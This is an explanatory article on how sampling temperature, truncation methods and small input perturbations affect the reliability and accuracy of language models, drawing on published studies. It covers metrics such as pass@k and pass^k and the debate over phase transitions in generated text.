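# Sampling temperature, input perturbations and the reliability of neural networks

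## Two sources of variation: the sampler and the input

A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and scores every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the passage. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents produce their output by repeating this step many times. Here, a reliable system is one that gives the correct output every time, across repeated runs and across inputs that mean the same thing. Two separate things can reduce reliability. The program that picks the tokens usually picks partly at random, so the same question can get several answers. The network's scores can also shift when the question contains a typing error or a synonym, and then the answer may change even if nothing is random.

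Image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "bus", normally vary only with the input, because they compute one score per category and report the highest. Much of what researchers know about sensitivity to the input comes from studying these classifiers. Researchers still disagree about whether that sensitivity is inherent in neural networks or fades as models grow and train on more data, and a measurement that combines the two sources of variation does little to settle the question.

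### From logits to text

A language model generates text one token at a time. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the network uses the whole sequence to compute a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A formula converts the logits into probabilities, and a sampler draws one token according to them. The software adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the network again, repeating the process until the sampler draws a token that marks the end of the answer or the text reaches a length limit.

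Sampling temperature, written T, enters at the conversion step. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, writes the probability of token i, whose logit is z_i, as

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1:

| Temperature | Logit 5 | Logit 3 | Logit 1 | Entropy (bits) |
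|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.20 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Here it would be zero if one token had all the probability, and 1.58 bits if all three were equally likely.

At a given temperature, token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The odds of one token against another are exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so a gap of 2 gives the leading token odds of about 55 to 1 at T = 0.5, 7.4 to 1 at T = 1 and 2.7 to 1 at T = 2. Each time the temperature doubles, the odds become their square root. The ranking of tokens by probability is the same at every positive temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution, and as T grows, all tokens approach equal probability.

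As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. Greedy decoding is this limit, where the program always picks that token instead of sampling. It is deterministic in theory, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) note in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* that the same prompt can still yield different tokens depending on how many other prompts the hardware processes alongside it.

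Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, nearly all of which make no sense as the next word, and the sampler occasionally draws one of these. Truncation excludes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, describes the common rules. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least p, and min-p keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's probability. In the example above, min-p with a fraction of 0.05 removes the third token at T = 1, where the threshold is 4.3%, but keeps it at T = 2, where the threshold is 3.3% and the token's probability is 9%. The same setting can therefore keep different tokens at different temperatures, at least when the program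 applies temperature before truncation. Vendors' default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to La Rosa, and some models' text becomes incoherent not far above that range.

### Before and after the logits

Temperature is applied after the network has computed its logits, which is why the logits were 5, 3 and 1 in every row of the table and only the draw changed. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that temperature sets how widely the decoder explores a distribution the model has already produced, and adds no knowledge to the model. Over a whole answer, temperature can also affect the logits indirectly. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that each drawn token becomes input for everything that follows. An odd draw early on therefore leads to different logits later, although the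 network's rule for turning text into logits stays the same.

An input perturbation is a small change to the input, so it takes effect before sampling begins. Even a trivial edit can alter how the software splits the text into tokens, and *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) points out that the difference then carries through the whole computation. Suppose a reworded prompt moves the three logits from 5, 3 and 1 to 3.9, 4.1 and 1. Greedy decoding now always outputs the second token instead of the first. At T = 1 the change is less abrupt, with the first token's probability dropping from 87% to 44%. Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes the sampler's randomness but does not reduce sensitivity to the input. It can even make the effect of a rewording look starker, because a modest shift in the logits can change the output completely.

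The greedy token changes exactly when some rival's logit gains more on the leader's than the gap that separated them. In the example, the gap was 2 and the rival gained 2.2. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states this condition for the tiny logit changes that come from rounding numbers differently, but it holds for changes of any origin. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a matching guarantee that the greedy token cannot change as long as its lead exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes. When the two leading tokens have nearly equal logits, almost any edit to the input is enough to change the greedy token.

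In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, at temperature zero on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Typing errors alone reduced its accuracy by roughly 2%. Because the temperature was zero, the sampler is unlikely to have caused the drop.

At higher temperatures the two sources mix, and telling them apart takes repeated runs. Fix one question and let p_v be the chance of a correct answer when the question has wording v. If one scores each run 1 or 0, the variance of the scores splits into two parts:

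total variance = Var_v(p_v) + E_v[p_v (1 − p_v)]

Some of the variation in a model's answers comes from the wording of the prompt and some from the sampler. One model might always succeed on half the wordings and always fail on the others, while another has an even chance on every wording. With one run per wording, both would get about half their answers right and be indistinguishable, but ten runs per wording would easily separate them. Romanou and colleagues used one run per prompt, so they describe their figure for the prompt's share of the variance as an upper bound wherever generation is random.

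### Kinds of perturbation

Perturbations can be random, natural or adversarial. A random perturbation, such as pixel noise or randomly swapped letters, is chosen without regard to the network. Natural perturbations are those that cameras and people produce, such as blur, typing errors or rewording. An adversarial perturbation is found by deliberately searching for a change that makes the network fail, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) separates the last two kinds for image classifiers, building its tests from common corruptions and leaving out worst-case changes. A network that withstands one kind of perturbation may still fail on another. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network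 can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to adversarial attack.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared several kinds of input perturbation on six small language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For the adversarial kind, they picked token positions at random and used the model's gradients, which estimate how each possible swap would affect its errors, to list the 50 replacements at each position estimated to do the most damage. They then tested these and kept the most damaging. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. The tokens found by the search disrupted the output more in all six models. Since the positions and the number of edits matched, the extra damage must come from the search.

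Their figures for milder edits are not directly comparable, because one rate counts characters and the other counts words. Replacing 5% of characters with neighbouring keys on the keyboard made GPT-2's continuation differ from the original continuation by 0.51, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Replacing 5% of words with synonyms produced a difference of 0.13. At 5% per character, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one error, so the typing errors affected far more of the text.

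Input edits also differ in whether they should change the answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", two ways of making the same request. Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to find it. Brittleness is a change in output under such an edit. The opposite fault is keeping the same output when an edit should change it.

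Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested whether six models that were then at the frontier respond to small edits that change a task's meaning. They took 50 programming exercises, changed a pivotal word in each, such as "max" to "min", and ran the resulting code against the tests for the original exercise. Code that still passed had ignored the edit. Only 54% of the generated programs failed, and this figure probably overstates how often the models responded to the edit, because code that was simply broken also failed. They sampled at T = 0.7, so some of the variation comes from the sampler. A model that ignored every edit would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmless rewordings, which is a reason to include both harmless and meaning-changing edits in an evaluation.

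### Accuracy, agreement, pass@k and pass^k

Let p be the chance that a single run answers a given question correctly at a given temperature. Accuracy is the average of p over all questions, E[p]. Agreement is the chance that repeated runs on the same input give the same answer, so a model that makes the same mistake every time has perfect agreement. Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure, outcome consistency, for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, with p estimated from repeated runs. The value of (2p − 1)² is one for a task that always succeeds or always fails and zero for a task that succeeds half the time.

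Two further measures concern k independent runs on the same question:

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

pass^k = E[p^k]

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, where automatic tests can pick the one working program out of a hundred. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for tasks such as customer service, in which every attempt has to be right.

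The pass^k metric raises each task's success rate to the power k before averaging across tasks, and this order makes a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row about 2% of the time. The measured pass^8 was about 25%, because the model solved some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever.

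From n runs with c successes, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for a question as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With 5 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, the estimate of pass^k is 22%, while squaring the observed success rate would give 25%. Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k as if the observed success rate were the true one gives a biased estimate. Both of Yao and colleagues' estimates also assume that the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, for an agent, this means an earlier attempt must not change the environment for the next one.

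Whether reliability falls as temperature rises depends on which of these one means. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) plot p against T for single questions and call the curve the temperature profile. At T = 0, with no other sources of randomness, p is either 1 or 0. They find that the curve typically either starts at 1 and declines, or starts at 0, rises to a peak and then declines. For example, given one yes-or-no question of each kind, p might fall to 0.9 for the first and rise to 0.1 for the second at some moderate temperature.

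| Measure | T = 0 | Moderate temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement between two runs | 100% | 82% |
| pass@10 | 50% | 83% |
| pass^10 | 50% | 17% |

The chance of ten correct answers in a row has dropped by two thirds, even though accuracy has not changed. Renze and Guven (2024) saw something similar in GPT-3.5 in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. On two of their exams, the success rates of individual problems differed significantly between temperatures while the average stayed about the same.

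Of these directions, only the one for agreement is guaranteed, because agreement starts at its maximum under greedy decoding and can only fall from there. Some of Orly and colleagues' easy questions get wrong answers at T = 0 but mostly correct ones with a little randomness. If a question's success rate rises from 0 to 95%, its pass^10 rises from 0 to 60%.

The best temperature can also depend on the measure. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, shows that this kind of shift comes from the mix of questions in a benchmark. On a single question, pass@k rises whenever p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, does, so the temperature that is best for one attempt is also best for a hundred. The best temperature for a benchmark changes with k only because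 p varies with temperature differently across questions and a larger k gives more weight to the hard ones. The shift therefore doesn't show that variety itself helps when there are many attempts. Jeong also constructs a mixture in which the best temperature falls as k grows.

The four measures reflect sensitivity to rewording only if the wording varies between runs. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and phrases the request anew in each conversation, so pass^k reflects variation in the input as well as in the agent's sampler. With a fixed prompt, greedy decoding makes pass^k equal to accuracy for every k, but rewording the question may still change the answer.

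## How higher temperature turns into errors in a long answer

An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred draws, one per token, and a single bad draw can make the rest of the answer wrong. The harm from a higher temperature depends on how much it raises the chance of a bad draw at each step and on how a bad draw affects the text that follows.

### Odds on a single token

The odds between two tokens are exp(gap / T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. A lead of 10 logits therefore gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 at T = 1 and 790 to 1 at T = 1.5. With a lead of 1 logit, the weaker token gets 27% of the draws between the two at T = 1 and 34% at T = 1.5. Raising the temperature this much therefore rarely overturns a large lead over a single rival, but it makes a close choice even less certain. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses this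 effect to gauge how firmly a model has stored a fact, by finding the "breaking" temperature at which the model loses confidence in its answer.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives a model's probabilities for the next word in a real sentence, which says that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At T = 1, the model gives "light" 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At T = 3, far above any usual setting, it gives them 34.4% and 8.1%. The odds of "light" over "sunlight" fall from 76:1 to about 4:1, which is the cube root, as the formula requires.

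At T = 3, "light" is still four times as likely as the next most likely token, but it is sampled only about one time in three. Most of the probability it lost went to tokens outside the six most likely, whose combined share rose from about 0.1% at T = 1 to 46%.

### From one token to two hundred

As a simplified example, suppose that at every step the right token's logit is 18 higher than that of each of 50,000 other tokens. The odds of sampling the right token rather than any particular wrong one are 66 million to 1 at T = 1 and 160,000 to 1 at T = 1.5. But there are 50,000 wrong tokens, so the odds of sampling any of them rather than the right one are 50,000 × exp(−18 / T).

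| Temperature | Chance of a wrong token at each step | Chance of 200 tokens without a slip | Average number of tokens up to the first slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00003% | 99.99% | 2.9 million |
| 1 | 0.08% | 86% | 1,300 |
| 1.2 | 1.5% | 5% | 66 |
| 1.5 | 23.5% | nearly zero | 4 |

A small increase in temperature, from T = 1 to T = 1.2, makes slips 20 times as frequent. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a slip. At T = 1, a 2,000-token answer would have only a 22% chance of containing none.

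The odds of a slip rise steeply because temperature appears inside an exponential. Since 50,000 is exp(10.8), the odds equal exp(10.8 − 18 / T), and they reach one to one when T is 18 / 10.8, or about 1.66. In general, the wrong tokens together are as likely as the right one when T equals the gap divided by the natural logarithm of the number of wrong tokens. Anything that widens the gap, as reinforcement learning often does, raises this temperature.

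In real text, unlike in the example, the leads vary from step to step, and many of the tokens that the example counts as wrong would do no harm. Nguyen and colleagues also show a fantasy story that breaks off after "The battle that ensued". The probability of the model's top choice, "was", falls from 70% at T = 1 to 12% at T = 3, but "lasted", "between" and "left" would continue the sentence just as well.

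A model can also recover from a slip by ignoring or correcting it. If only one slip in ten spoiled the answer, the chance of a sound 200-token answer at T = 1.2 would be 74% instead of 5%. At T = 1.5, the chance would still be under 1%. Harmless slips and recoveries therefore raise the temperature at which most long answers fail, but they don't prevent the failure.

Errors can also make further errors more likely, which works in the opposite direction. An odd token becomes part of the context and may make the network's next predictions less confident. If an error cut the right token's lead from 18 logits to 15, the chance of another error at T = 1 would rise from 0.08% to 1.5%, the same increase as raising the temperature to 1.2 would cause with the lead still at 18.

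### The unreliable tail

These low-probability tokens cause problems even at T = 1. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, called them the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each have a small probability but together are sampled too often. They had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue web pages for up to 200 tokens. Sampling from the full distribution at T = 1 often produced incoherent text. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales mentioned a migration of "umidauda", a word the model had made up.

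To compare this output with human writing, Holtzman and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The human text scored 12.4 and the sampled text 22.7. If the model's probabilities had matched human writing exactly, the two scores would have been about the same. They concluded that unlikely tokens create contexts from which the model has difficulty returning to normal text. This is consistent with early errors causing later ones, but the gap in perplexity does not show how much comes from the unlikely tokens themselves and how much from their effect on later tokens.

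Lowering the temperature to 0.9 brought perplexity down to 10.3, but lower temperatures also made the text more repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, which they called nucleus sampling, to remove the tail without sharpening the rest of the distribution. With p = 0.95, perplexity was 13.1, close to the human figure. Top-p also did best on a score that combines human ratings with a statistical test of how easily generated text can be told apart from human text. But to compute that score, the researchers had to mix some of the untruncated distribution back in, because the test heavily penalises any method that gives most tokens a probability of zero.

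Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, offer a mathematical reason why the tail is unreliable and why cutting it off helps. A language model computes all its logits from an internal list of numbers that is much shorter than the vocabulary, so it cannot set every token's probability independently. If the true probabilities vary in more ways than the list can represent, some errors are unavoidable. They consider this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, one likely source of tail errors among several.

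The proof uses the fact that probabilities sum to one, so a model can overestimate some tokens only by underestimating others. Let δ be the largest amount by which the model underestimates the logarithm of any token's true probability. Then it can overestimate a token's probability by at most 1 − exp(−δ). A token that could never occur in real text has a true probability of zero, so a cut-off at or above this limit will always remove it.

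The guarantee requires a high cut-off. For δ = 0.05 the cut-off is 4.9%, which would exclude many good words, and if the model gave some token half its true probability, the cut-off would be 50%. The theorem explains why a threshold helps, but it does not give a practical value for it.

### Top-p, min-p and the dispute over min-p

Top-p and min-p both remove the tail at ordinary temperatures, but they behave differently at higher ones. In the example with 50,000 rivals, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the right token as long as that token has at least 90% of the probability, which is true up to about T = 1.38. Above that, top-p adds tokens from the tail until the total reaches 90%. At T = 1.5 it keeps about 29,000 wrong tokens, and the chance of drawing one is 15%, compared with 23.5% without truncation.

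Min-p compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token, instead of adding up probabilities as top-p does. With a fraction of 0.1, it keeps every token within 2.3 × T logits of the most likely one, so it excludes a tail 18 logits behind until T reaches about 7.8. In the rainbow sentence at T = 3, "light" has a probability of 38% under top-p and 81% under min-p. All these figures assume that the program applies temperature before truncating. If it truncates first, raising the temperature does not change which tokens are allowed.

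Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their clearest evidence comes from testing Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At T = 1.5, the model solved 18.4% of the problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At T = 0.7, top-p was slightly ahead, at 36.1% to 35.2%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, min-p scored 26.3% at T = 2 and top-p scored 6.5%. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The min-p result shows that the model was still producing usable answers, but it is little evidence that the model was reasoning well.

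*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence and rejected the broader claim. The original analysis of human ratings had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with plain sampling and with top-p, for quality and for diversity, at three temperatures. Five of these 12 comparisons favoured min-p at the 5% significance level, but after correction for the number of tests only one did, for quality against plain sampling at T = 3.

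Schaeffer and colleagues also ran GSM8K on a range of small models at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They compared each sampler's best score over the same number of tries, because a method with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky high score. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers. With a different prompt format, it scored higher than the others for 2 of 12 models. Nguyen and colleagues had also stated that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, but withdrew the figure after Schaeffer and colleagues questioned it.

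In their revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at a fixed temperature, arguing that users often choose a temperature and keep it. They also cite independent replications and a second human study. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that in the second study min-p led only at settings where its own ratings were below its best.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Comparing each sampler's best score reveals little about how fast performance falls above the best temperature, and on GSM8K it falls more slowly with min-p. Min-p mainly protects against a temperature that is too high, and the evidence shows no clear advantage from it for someone free to choose the temperature.

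### Is the collapse a phase transition?

At low temperatures, some models repeat themselves endlessly, and at high temperatures their text turns to gibberish. Several researchers have asked whether a phase transition separates the two, like the one that occurs when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Strictly, a phase transition is a change that becomes perfectly sharp as the system, here the text, grows infinitely long. A change that stays smooth in that limit, however steep, is called a crossover.

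Researchers look for a transition in how correlations between parts of a text weaken with distance. Correlations level off at some value above zero in an ordered system and shrink exponentially in a disordered one. At the critical point between the two, they typically follow a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential over long distances. Correlations in human writing also roughly follow a power law, so some physicists suspect that language is near a critical point.

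Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, make the most detailed case for a true transition. They generated at least 10,000 texts per setting without truncation, using Pythia, a family of open research models. They labelled each word by its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts another further on. At T = 0.4 the correlation levelled off above zero with distance, at T = 1 it followed a power law, and at T = 1.6 it fell faster.

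Below about T = 1, the sum of the correlations over a text grew in proportion to the text's length, while above that temperature it settled at a fixed value. This dependence on length is the best evidence for a real transition, because it indicates what would happen in an infinitely long text. The pattern also appeared in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and in small models for five other languages. It emerged after roughly 100 of 143,000 training steps.

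Nakaishi and colleagues add that the model's probabilities fit human text best at T = 1. This is weaker support, since training fits the model to human text at that temperature. They also suggest that many modern models rarely loop at low temperatures because their text may stay natural for longer than a typical answer lasts.

Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, had two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, continue the opening of *Moby-Dick*, and measured how similar in meaning words were at different distances. Periodic repetition disappeared at about T = 0.8. He tested temperatures 0.3 apart, so the change could lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1 and could be either a jump or a steep slope. In that range, the power law relating similarity to distance held only up to about 2,000 words. In his high-temperature samples, errors compounded,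 and the text went from nonsense to gibberish as it grew longer. At moderate temperatures, the text sometimes recovered from gibberish to readable prose and then decayed again.

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly the whole distribution of outputs changes as the temperature rises. For one prompt, with ten-token continuations from the smallest Pythia model, the rate of change peaked near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. The paper describes the output as frozen below the lower temperature, sensible between the two and random above the upper one. The temperatures of these peaks varied strongly with the prompt, and many prompts gave a peak near T = 1.

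Arnold and colleagues think the upper change is better described as a crossover. It resembles a known effect in physical systems with a limited number of energy levels, whose response to heating peaks at a certain temperature without any phase transition. They found the same kind of change in a model that draws words by their overall frequency and ignores context. No word in that model influences any other, so it can't have a true transition of the magnetic kind, which requires parts that influence one another. In the example with 50,000 rivals, the chance of a wrong token also climbs smoothly, from 1.5% at T = 1.2 to 86% at T = 2, although each step is independent of the rest.

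Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, tested whether power laws are good evidence of a critical point. They used an artificial language with a known grammar instead of a neural network. Each text starts from one symbol, and each symbol produces two in the next round, which gives 1,024 tokens after ten rounds. They could calculate the exact probability of every next token, apply a temperature to it and sample, which isolated the effect of temperature from any flaws in a trained model.

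Correlations followed a power law at every temperature tested. Raising the temperature weakened them and made them fall faster with distance, but the change was gradual, with no sign of a critical temperature. The power law comes from the language's tree structure. In a simplified version of the language, each step along a branch multiplies the correlation by some factor q below one. Two tokens at a distance r in the text are about 2 × log₂(r) steps apart on the tree, so their correlation is q^(2 log₂ r), which equals r^(2 log₂ q). Exponential decay along the branches becomes a power law along the text, whatever the value of q. A power law in generated text therefore doesn't prove that the temperature is critical.

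The grammar also illustrates why the tail matters. When Kühn and Rosenow gave forbidden combinations a probability of exactly zero, raising the temperature could not produce them, and strong correlations survived even at high temperatures. Raising the temperature gradually weakened the structure when they allowed violations with a total probability of 10%. The second case applies to an untruncated language model, because the softmax formula gives every token some probability.

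Kühn and Rosenow's result does not rule out a transition in real language models, because their artificial language has only 16 tokens, which leaves almost no tail of unlikely tokens, and its tree has a fixed shape. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports a genuine transition in an artificial language whose rules depend on context, but the researchers varied a property of the grammar instead of the sampling temperature. Nakaishi and colleagues also measured correlations that grow with text length, which the fixed-tree result does not explain.

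## What happens to accuracy as temperature rises

Average accuracy hardly changes on most tests between T = 0 and T = 1, but accuracy on individual questions changes much more. As the temperature rises, a model becomes less likely to solve some questions and more likely to solve others, and these changes largely cancel out in the average.

### From T = 0 to T = 1

In 2024, Renze and Guven ran an early systematic test on nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from ten existing sets on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Each model answered every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, and no model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question version, and its results gave a p-value of 0.403, meaning that differences at least as large as those observed would arise about 40% of the time if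 temperature had no effect.

Renze and Guven's statistical test, the Kruskal–Wallis test, could easily have missed a small effect. It treats the results at each temperature as if they came from a different set of questions, although the questions were the same throughout. Models got most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and these large differences between questions hide a small shift in average accuracy. By a rough calculation, accuracy at two temperatures would have to differ by about 13 percentage points on the 100-question exam, or 4 points on the longer one, for the test to detect the difference. Multiple-choice scoring can also miss errors, because a partly wrong explanation can still end in the right letter.

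A more recent paper, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), avoids the statistical problem by comparing each question's results at two temperatures, with all other settings fixed. It tested four newer open models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts that sources report differently. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August, and a model has to give both dates from memory to get full credit.

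| Model | Full credit at T = 0 | Full credit at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% |

The largest change was under half a percentage point, and none was statistically significant (p ≥ 0.53). This is better evidence than the 2024 result that the average barely changes, although it covers only one kind of question and two temperatures.

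These figures also imply that many individual results changed. Gemma's total rose from 124 to 129 questions. The paired test that Pan and colleagues used counts only questions whose result differs between the two temperatures. For a net change of five to give a p-value of 0.53 or more, at least about 40 questions must have switched, for instance 23 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Some of these would also have switched between two runs at T = 1, since each run draws its tokens at random.

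Renze and Guven saw similar shifts in GPT-3.5 on analytical reasoning questions from a law school admission test and on school mathematics. At T = 0, the model answered each question either correctly on all ten attempts or incorrectly on all ten, while from T = 0.1 upwards its results were more mixed.

High temperatures may do more harm when a model writes code, because one wrong token can break a program. In *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection*, Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025) had GPT-4 repair 20 short faulty programs three times at each of T = 0, 0.5 and 1. They report more failed repairs at high temperatures, but the evidence is weak because there were only 60 attempts per temperature.

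### Does instruction tuning protect accuracy?

Grover set out to test whether sparse models, which use only part of their network for each token, are especially sensitive to temperature. Three models attempted 240 short problems, such as (45 − 12) × 3 + 7, without truncation. OLMoE is a sparse base model, Mixtral is sparse and instruction-tuned, and Qwen2.5 is instruction-tuned but not sparse. Grover ran greedy decoding once and each of the other settings four times.

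| Model | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B (base) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (instruction-tuned) | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (instruction-tuned) | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |

Only the base model got worse, and Grover concludes that instruction tuning, rather than sparsity, determines how well a model withstands randomness. A plausible explanation is that instruction tuning concentrates probability on the requested kind of answer, which widens the gap in probability between the correct token and the alternatives.

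But the data are too weak to establish this. OLMoE fell from 14 correct problems out of 240 to an average of 9. It was the only base model and had the fewest active parameters, about 1.3 billion per token compared with 3 billion for Qwen and 13 billion for Mixtral, so the decline could come from its size or some other feature of the model. Grover acknowledges that the comparison lacks a base model without sparsity.

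Grover counted the first whole number in the output as the answer, so a model that restated the problem before solving it would usually be marked wrong. OLMoE almost never followed the instruction to give only a number, while Qwen always did. Qwen's answers were therefore only a few tokens long and sampling had few chances to introduce an error, so its steady accuracy is little evidence of how temperature affects longer answers.

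### Above T = 1

Renze and Guven also tested GPT-3.5 at higher temperatures. Its accuracy began to fall soon after T = 1 and reached zero at around 1.6. Random guessing would have scored 20 to 25% on most of these questions, so a score of zero means the model was no longer producing readable answers.

The temperature at which accuracy drops depends on the model and the task. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models on six abilities at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with top-p set to 0.9. Instruction-following scores barely changed up to T = 1 and then dropped abruptly, between 1.0 and 1.3 for small models, between 1.3 and 1.6 for medium ones, and between 1.6 and 1.9 for large ones. The drop was milder for large models.

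Larger models were less sensitive to temperature on all six abilities. The table gives the relative spread in score across temperatures for the most sensitive model in each size group. B stands for billions of parameters.

| Ability | Small (1B–4B) | Medium (6B–13B) | Large (40B–80B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |
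| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Summarisation | 154% | 89% | 4% |

This pattern would arise if larger models give the right token a bigger lead over the alternatives, which takes a higher temperature to overcome. The age of the models is unlikely to explain it, because most of the small models were newer than the large ones. Translation was still sensitive to temperature in large models and was most accurate near T = 0. The models translated from English into languages such as Khmer, Maltese and Icelandic, which probably make up little of the training data, so the right token may have had only a small lead.

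Medium and large models did slightly better at causal reasoning at T = 1.3 than at lower temperatures, and Li and colleagues recommend the same setting for creative writing with these models. Small models scored only about 7 points above chance on causal reasoning at most temperatures, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Li and colleagues then built a program that predicts which ability a prompt requires and sets the temperature accordingly. On three language-understanding tasks, it raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 25% at T = 1 to 49%. Llama-3-8B gained about one percentage point, and the larger Mixtral did not improve.

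Most of the smallest model's large gain came from a yes-or-no task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy on that task rose from 20% to 50%, which is no better than random guessing. At T = 1 the model probably often failed to give a valid answer, and lowering the temperature fixed that without making it any better at the task.

The breakdown temperatures are approximate. Li and colleagues tested temperatures 0.3 apart, compressed the models to 4-bit precision and used GPT-3.5 to grade three of the six abilities. They also report inconsistent thresholds for large models, placing the drop in instruction following below T = 2 but concluding from a separate test up to T = 4 that the threshold is above 2. Truncation also affects the breakdown temperatures, because top-p at 0.9 removes much of the low-probability tail that would otherwise cause problems at lower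 temperatures.

### Long documents

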